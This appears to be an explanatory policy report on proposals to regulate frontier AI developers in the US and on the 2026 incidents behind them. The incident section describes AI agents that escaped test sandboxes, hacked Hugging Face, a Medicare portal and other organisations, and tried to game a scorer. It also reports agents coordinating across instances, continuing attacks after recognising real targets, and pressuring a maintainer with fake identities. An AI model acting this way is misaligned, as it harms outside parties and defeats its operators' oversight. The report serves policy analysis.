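# Whether to regulate frontier AI developers: incidents, regulatory capture and political pressure

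## What is being decided, and which rules already exist?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The European Union and a few American states have passed safety laws aimed at these companies. The US Congress has not passed one, and the dispute in December 2026 is about whether it should.

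President Donald Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, and in September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with him. Democrats, many of whom have promised binding rules, won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Several bills are circulating, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could be included in a final law.

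The question became urgent over the summer and autumn. AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face; a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning; and the heads of several developers called for a slower pace. Trump replied by asking when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, thinks companies that want to slow down should simply do so, while the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, wants "decisive congressional action immediately", according to KDLG's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. Ordinary law applies to these companies whichever side wins, and the dispute is over how much to add to it.

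### The terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers usually identify these companies by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), by revenue, or by both. The level at which a rule starts to apply is its *threshold*, and the usual American compute threshold is 10²⁶ operations.

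An *incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside what its developer authorized, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Legal definitions tend to be narrower. The main House bill, the FRONTIER Act, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events: someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model); a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm; the developer loses control of the model; or the model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not define "loss of control." This matters because if an agent breaks out of a test and into another company's servers without causing a catastrophe, the event would often count only if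 it qualifies as a loss of control.

*Regulation* means binding rules that a government makes for an industry and enforces, as distinct from general law and voluntary promises. *Liability* is the duty to pay for harm one has caused, which courts enforce after the harm occurs. *Self-policing* covers safety measures that companies set and enforce themselves, alone or by voluntary agreement. A *third-party audit* is a check of a developer's safety practices by an outside body. Many arguments about audits are about whether the developer or someone else chooses and pays that body. *Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject.

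*Regulatory capture* is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest because of the regulated industry's influence on policymakers. *Coercion* is getting someone to act by threatening harm, rather than by persuading them or campaigning in public.

### The options, from lightest to heaviest

Congress could add no new rules and rely on general law. Negligence law, contract law and criminal statutes such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal anti-hacking law, cover AI companies as they cover everyone else. Utah kept relying on general law for frontier safety in 2026, when a transparency bill died in its senate. Congress could also strengthen general law under this approach. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would create new grounds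 for suing the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking.

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before public release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

California's SB 53, a disclosure law, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents to the state, but lets them decide most of what the plan contains. Mandatory audits add an outside check. An auditor can assess whether a company follows its plan, or whether the plan is any good, which is much harder. The FRONTIER Act would require the first assessment for large developers and both for the very largest.

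A power to suspend lets an official stop a particular model. Under the EU AI Act, for example, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under licensing, no model can go on sale until a regulator approves it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose licensing for advanced AI and federal charters for the companies that build it, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. They also want the strictest option, a ban, for "superintelligence", roughly a system that outperforms people at most mental work.

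### Rules in force or signed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an authority within 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law does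 not require audits. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

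Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, a frontier safety bill, shortly before the first large federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists SB 315 beside the California and New York laws as a closely related statute.

Two other California bills deal with the people who check AI systems. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm. AB 1405, from Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would originally have created a public register of AI auditors and a channel for complaints about them. Neither bill, in its original form, required frontier developers to undergo an audit.

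The EU AI Act covers smaller models than the American rules do. Since August 2, 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with lighter duties for some openly released models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models must also test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American developers that sell frontier models in Europe are therefore already bound by these rules, whatever Congress does.

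The White House accord of September 29, 2026, is not legally binding. Trump signed it with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. AP describes it as a mostly voluntary program in which internal and external auditors assess safety, and says it does not rule out later regulation. The accord and the main House bill both include outside auditors, but a company that stops inviting them under the accord breaks no law.

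### Bills in Congress

Congress has enacted none of the bills below. The current Congress, the 119th, ends in early January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then lapses, and a sponsor has to introduce it again.

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed proposal. It began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, days after Trump's executive order (Roll Call, 2026). They then split the draft up by committee. Eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), and the safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte introduced it on July 23, according to the legislative record in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026),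 though some accounts, including Crowell & Moring's, date it to June. In September he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December.

The July text sorts developers into tiers, and each tier carries the duties of those below it:

- Anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report by the time of release and report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.
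- A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must also register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with that framework, and report catastrophic risks from its models, including models it uses only in-house.
- A "very large" developer, above $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also retain an "independent verification organization", a private body with a federal license that judges whether the safeguards are adequate.

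A company moves up a tier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending tests. A laboratory that has spent billions but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, which seems odd for a law about dangerous models.

Mitigation counts as "adequate" when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. This test sets no fixed limit on risk, so a model with huge expected benefits could pass while carrying a danger that many people would refuse.

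The bill lets a developer pay its annual auditor but forbids either from holding a financial interest in the other. The rules for verification organizations are stricter. They must demonstrate independence from the AI industry, and they lose their license if models they verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

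The bill's strongest provision is the emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary finding, would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only with a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Developers could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day for breaking an order, compared with $1 million for breaching the bill's other duties, and willful violations would be crimes. The section also limits the government, because it would be the only means by which any federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds.

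The Under Secretary can raise the compute and money thresholds but cannot lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less compute, only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover those models.

Trahan is already rewriting the bill and published an outline of the new version, but not the full text, on November 19, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would displace only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also broaden the duty to report incidents. Developers would face new disclosure and audit rules on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to develop more advanced ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without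 him.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of advanced AI systems to keep a working method of shutting those systems down, and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

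Accounts differ on whether the Sanders and Casar bill has been introduced. On September 3, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* called it "forthcoming legislation". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the two lawmakers as "unveiling" it on September 23. Their own release from that day, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, says "introduced". Crowell & Moring also says they introduced it in both houses. Neither the release nor the law firm gives a bill number. The safe reading is that the sponsors published a text on September 23 and say they introduced it.

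Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before release. Individuals could face 20 years in prison, and companies could lose their charters.

The definition of superintelligence changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, included any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later release requires that a system "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The earlier wording might well have outlawed products already on sale. It is unclear whether even the later bill would cover existing systems, because Crowell & Moring list the ability to enter secured systems without authorization among its criteria, and OpenAI's agents showed that ability in July.

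PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reported that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 ahead of the midterms. In July, Warner had released a broad AI framework that proposed a SAFE AI Act. That act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology lead the testing and verification of models, and would ban software meant to bypass safety controls.

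The oldest of these proposals is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in autumn 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports a fine of at least $1 million a day for anyone who releases a model without complying, including by publishing its weights for others to run. The bill comes close to requiring a license, since developers must take part in the program before they can release a model, but a bad test result would apparently not block release by itself. However, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days,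 with licensing among the options.

| Measure | Who it covers | Main duties and penalties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500M revenue | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days; up to $1M per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same compute and revenue lines | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours; up to $1M, then $3M | Signed; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
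| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Frontier safety duties related to those of California and New York | Passed by early June 2026 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, testing, risk reduction, incident reports; up to 3% of turnover or €15M | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 |
| White House accord | Six signatory companies | Internal and external safety auditors; no legal penalty | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary |
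| FRONTIER Act | Three tiers above 10²⁶ operations | Reports, audits, verification, emergency orders; $1M to $10M per violation per day | Introduced July 23; revision outlined November 19 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of advanced systems | Working shutdown method; federal shutdown orders | Introduced July 23 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Any person or company | Ban, pause, approval before release; up to 20 years in prison | Text published September 23; sponsors say introduced |
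| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Federal testing before release; at least $1M per day | Unveiled autumn 2025; not enacted |

### The preemption dispute

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides state law when the two conflict. Congress can go further and pass a preemption clause that forbids states to legislate on a subject at all, even where a company could easily obey both laws. Such a clause acts as a ceiling. Congress can also set a floor, which is a minimum that states may exceed.

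Republicans and the White House have tried several times to limit state AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and barring states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. The order relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions because a president cannot cancel a state statute by order. In March 2026, the White House sent Congress a framework seeking a "minimally burdensome national standard".

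The White House has also intervened in individual states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, sponsored the Utah transparency bill that failed this year. It would have required safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection from developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. After a House committee passed the bill without dissent, the White House sent the state senate's majority leader a letter saying it was "categorically opposed", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

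The June discussion draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but let them regulate how people use the models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported critics' objection that the building stage matters most for safety. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that two industry associations supported the draft, while the co-chairs of a House Democratic AI commission, including Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

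The FRONTIER Act's July clause covers a narrower subject. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors and their rules on how people and businesses use AI. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover existing statutes, because Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. Her November outline would instead set a federal minimum that states could exceed. New York's 72-hour deadline, which would give way to the federal reporting rule under the July clause, would stand under the outline if it gave the public more protection.

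The industry argues for a ceiling because it would make the rules uniform. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued in a December debate that conflicting state rules burden smaller businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. Using its own assumptions, it also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption.

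These figures cover all state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act would displace three frontier statutes, and the California and New York laws reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Small businesses have little to fear from these statutes. A stronger version of the industry's concern is that a company operating nationwide has to follow the strictest state's law, so that state sets policy for everyone. Adam Kovacevich of the Chamber of Progress, a tech industry policy group, complained to NPR in June of a "creep of blue state laws" on frontier models, according to the report KDLG carried. A federal floor would not solve this problem, because states could still pass stricter laws.

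Opponents of a ceiling doubt that Congress would keep its rules up to date. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in the debate with Schruers. He would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, a division similar to the one in the July clause. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that she generally dislikes a patchwork of state laws but wants states to keep their powers until strong federal legislation exists. Her position seems the most defensible on the evidence so far, because a ceiling has real advantages when working federal rules are in place, but without them it leaves only general law and voluntary promises.

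### What the November majorities can do

Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans there. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would be short by 11 senators and up to 31 representatives. A binding law that Trump opposes would therefore need many Republicans to vote against him, or it would have to be attached to a bill he wants to sign. Lawmakers are now trying to attach chip export controls to the annual defense bill.

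Congress can use some of its powers without the president's signature. The new committee chairs can subpoena documents and call executives to testify, and the majority in either house can block any bill that would preempt state laws. Blocking preemption may matter most in the short run, because it lets states keep regulating AI. Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in Utah.

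Enforcement of a law would also depend partly on the administration in office. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, would choose the Under Secretary who writes the detailed rules and would alone decide whether to issue an emergency order. An administration hostile to binding rules could leave those powers unused. The July bill partly addresses this by letting state attorneys general who opt in sue developers over the reporting, audit and verification duties, but they could not suspend a model.

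## What happened in the 2026 incidents, and what do they show?

Between April and July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of at least five outside organizations, and agents in a British government test tried to slip malicious code into public software. An agent is a model connected to software tools so it can carry out long tasks step by step.

Most of these agents were taking hacking tests, which developers run to find out how much damage a model could do in the wrong hands. To measure the model's full ability, developers test it without many of the safeguards used in their commercial products. They usually run the tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the agent away from real targets.

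### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into its production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said the company had told law enforcement and did not know which model had carried out the attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

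According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, its agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers between July 11 and July 13. They took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and stored material in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its platform.

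OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet from environments meant to prevent this. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI closed the gaps it knew about and resumed hacking tests on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

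Axios concluded in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" the warning signs. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The company opened the decisive investigation only after another alert on July 19, and connected its tests to the Hugging Face break-in the next day. By then, Hugging Face had contained the attack.

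OpenAI also invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for ways to trick the program that scored them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that program worked. Their written reasoning shows that agents recognized the attack as outside their assigned task and took part anyway. The attack gained them nothing, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's scorer did not perform.

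The inquiry had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some judgment calls in the drafting, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, so the public depends largely on OpenAI to explain how its staff handled the warnings, which matters most for deciding whether the company was careless.

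### Anthropic's models and three organizations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its model, Claude, had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The six runs affected three organizations. Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that ran the test environment, had left a connection open.

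Anthropic considers the first incident the most serious. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the target was real.

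The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence of them had been in the test records for about three months when Anthropic began its review on July 23. Anthropic found all three incidents by the next day, notified the organizations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The first two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

### The Australian Medicare portal

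Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance program, Medicare, publishes aggregate statistics through an online portal. On June 18, American time, OpenAI was using an agent to research public spending on medicine. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent bypassed the restrictions and read both public and non-public files. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

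The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and said the information it accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Marles also said the agent's contacts with three other Australian websites appeared "entirely normal". But the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to documents the government later released to parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

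The way OpenAI notified the Australian government caused more anger than the breach itself. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, during a review it began after the Hugging Face incident. It told Services Australia on September 10, by emailing a mailbox where the public reports security flaws. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) puts the whole delay at 84 days. The government was also slow to act on the email. Services Australia did not open it for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on September 24.

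### The UK AI Security Institute's test runs

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the 19 were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

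That agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained the project, and it edited its earlier posts when someone challenged it. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no agent escaped from a sandbox. It had also arranged for the developers' safety filters to be switched off. General security monitoring detected the activity on July 28, three days after it began, and staff shut everything down within an hour. AISI notified GitHub, the website where most of the activity took place, and published its account by the end of August.

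| Case | Unauthorized activity | Operator noticed | Affected party learned | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | Detected it that week | July 16 from Hugging Face; July 21 from OpenAI |
| Anthropic and three organizations | From April | July 23–24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| OpenAI and Medicare | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |
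| AISI test runs | July 25–28 | July 28 | Before AISI published | By end of August |

Slow detection explains more of these delays than secrecy does. Anthropic took up to three months to notice its incidents and about a week to publish them. OpenAI took eight days to notice the Hugging Face attack and two more to announce its role. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and another four to send an email, which is hard to excuse.

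### "Rogue" agents or careless tests?

Journalists quickly adopted the word "rogue". PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) referred to OpenAI's "rogue models", and Scientific American headlined its story on the UK test runs *AI agents went rogue again*. Others use different terms. The programmer Simon Willison categorizes the Hugging Face case as one of several "accidental cyberattacks" on his blog, though Willison (2026) also quotes Modal's technology chief referring to a "rogue agent". The security writer Bruce Schneier prefers the term "genie behavior" for the AISI runs in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). OpenAI calls its agents' actions "misaligned". Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model.

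Much of this dispute comes from using "rogue" to make two different claims. One is that an agent went beyond what its operator authorized. That is plainly true of the Hugging Face, Medicare and AISI cases. It is less clear for some of Anthropic's runs, because the instructions set no limits on where the model could search and said that everything was simulated.

"Rogue" can also mean that an agent had aims of its own, but there is little evidence of this. In each case the agents were trying to complete an assigned task or get a passing score. The closest to an exception is OpenAI's finding that some agents stopped working on their assigned tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group, though this also grew out of attempts to pass a test.

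A lack of malice does not mean that the agents had no information about what they were doing. In records released in August, one agent's reasoning included the sentence "This is arguably unauthorized", and the attack went ahead. This undercuts the subheading that Fortune (2026) ran in late July, "The AI didn't know it was hacking". Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, whom Fortune quoted, may well be right that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

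There are two serious readings of the incidents. The first is that AI systems now exceed their authorized limits to pursue a goal when something blocks them. The Medicare incident did the least damage but is the best evidence for this reading, because nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. The AISI runs also support it. Some of those agents had instructions that made their tasks needlessly hard, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

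On the second reading, the companies contained their tests badly. OpenAI restarted hacking tests two days after discovering a serious internal compromise. Anthropic did not check that a supposedly sealed environment was sealed. AISI, which is not a company, had no live monitoring of agents it had connected to the internet.

Both readings are partly right, and each can support regulating something different. If the main problem is the models' behavior, rules should cover how models act when a task is impossible, which habits their training rewards, and when an official may suspend a model. METR has called for independent investigations that trace misbehavior to its causes in training, according to The Decoder. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner.

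If the main problem is containment, rules should target laboratories, with standards for isolating tests, monitoring them live, regularly reviewing test records and promptly notifying victims. An order suspending one model would do little good, since the next model would be tested under the same weak containment. However, containment rules for a few large companies would not be enough if the first reading is also correct. OpenAI expects many other models, including openly available ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

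### Four questions for each case

An incident can be alarming without justifying a new law. Four questions help to separate the two:

1. Did it harm or expose an outsider?
2. Did the developer lack a strong enough reason of its own to prevent it?
3. Did existing law already cover it?
4. Would a rule now under discussion have prevented it or revealed it sooner?

The incidents harmed Hugging Face, the three organizations in the Anthropic case and Medicare, though nobody has reported physical injury or large financial loss. In the AISI case, agents targeted real people and exposed them to malicious code, but the institute found no harm.

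OpenAI had good reasons to prevent the Hugging Face attack, since the same agents compromised its own infrastructure and the incident led it to delay some training. Yet on June 27, when stopping the test would have done the company little harm, its staff let it run. This is roughly what one would expect from weak incentives, because a company bears all the losses from stopping a test but only part of the risk of continuing it, while outsiders bear the rest. An ordinary mistake under uncertainty could have led to the same decision, and a single decision isn't enough to tell which it was.

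Anthropic had less reason to look for incidents before July, because two of its victims had noticed nothing and might never have complained. It deserves credit for searching and publishing anyway. OpenAI had little of its own at stake in the Medicare portal, and the late email to a public mailbox is consistent with that. Commercial pressure is harder to blame in AISI's case, because AISI sells no models and exists to find such dangers. Yet it says it did not reassess the risks quickly enough as the models improved.

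On the third question, general law applies to all of these events in principle, but nobody has yet shown how well it works. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before it knew who the attacker was. After OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. American anti-hacking law punishes intentional access, so it is hard to apply when no person chose the target. In September, Australia's government was still taking advice on whether OpenAI had committed any offence. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, and the ignored warnings would help a plaintiff, but victims can sue only after they learn of the breach. At least two of Anthropic's victims learned of theirs only because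 Anthropic told them.

The fourth question produces the most useful results because the details of a rule, such as its reporting deadline, matter a great deal. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack two days after the July 19 alert, faster than either California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours would require. A deadline would have helped only if the internal compromise of July 5 had counted as a reportable incident. New York's period would then have run out on July 8, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. California's would have run out on July 20, a week after the attack ended. Even under New York's deadline, a report would have prevented the attack only if someone had read it quickly and acted.

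Under the FRONTIER Act, the July 5 compromise and the Medicare breach would probably count only as a "loss of control", a term the bill doesn't define. If the Medicare breach did count, a 15-day deadline starting on August 12 would have made a report due by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI's email. But the report would have gone to an American office, and Australia would still have depended on that office to pass it on. The Australian government is considering its own mandatory reporting rule for AI companies whose systems hack others by mistake, which would address the Medicare problem more directly.

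A reporting deadline would not have revealed Anthropic's incidents sooner, because the company had not noticed them. If it had been required to review test records regularly, it might have found them in April. The FRONTIER Act's annual compliance audit would help only if the company had committed to such reviews in its safety framework. The bill's verification organizations would have a better chance of spotting an open internet connection.

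Rules that apply at release would not have covered the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Mandatory testing before release, which several bills propose, could increase this kind of risk. Three of the four cases arose from hacking tests, and a government tester ran one of those tests. Any law that requires more testing should also include rules for how testers must contain those tests.

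Stricter safeguards on commercial models can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers.

### What a count of incidents can show

The count of serious breaches went from almost none to several in a year. A simple calculation shows how far this supports the conclusion that the danger is rising fast.

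Suppose that serious breaches happen at random at some average yearly rate, which nobody knows. Before 2026, an observer expects about one every five years. Statisticians can express this belief as a gamma distribution, a curve over possible rates, with shape 1 and rate 5. It carries about as much weight as five years of watching and one breach seen. The expected number per year is the shape divided by the rate:

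1 ÷ 5 = 0.2

The observer then sees five breaches in one year. Hugging Face, Anthropic's three organizations and the Medicare portal make five. The rule for updating is to add the number of breaches to the shape and the number of years to the rate:

(1 + 5) ÷ (5 + 1) = 6 ÷ 6 = 1

The expected rate of serious breaches rises from 0.2 to 1 a year, and the chance of at least one in the following year rises from about 17 percent to about 60 percent. The true rate is still very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.4 to 1.9 a year.

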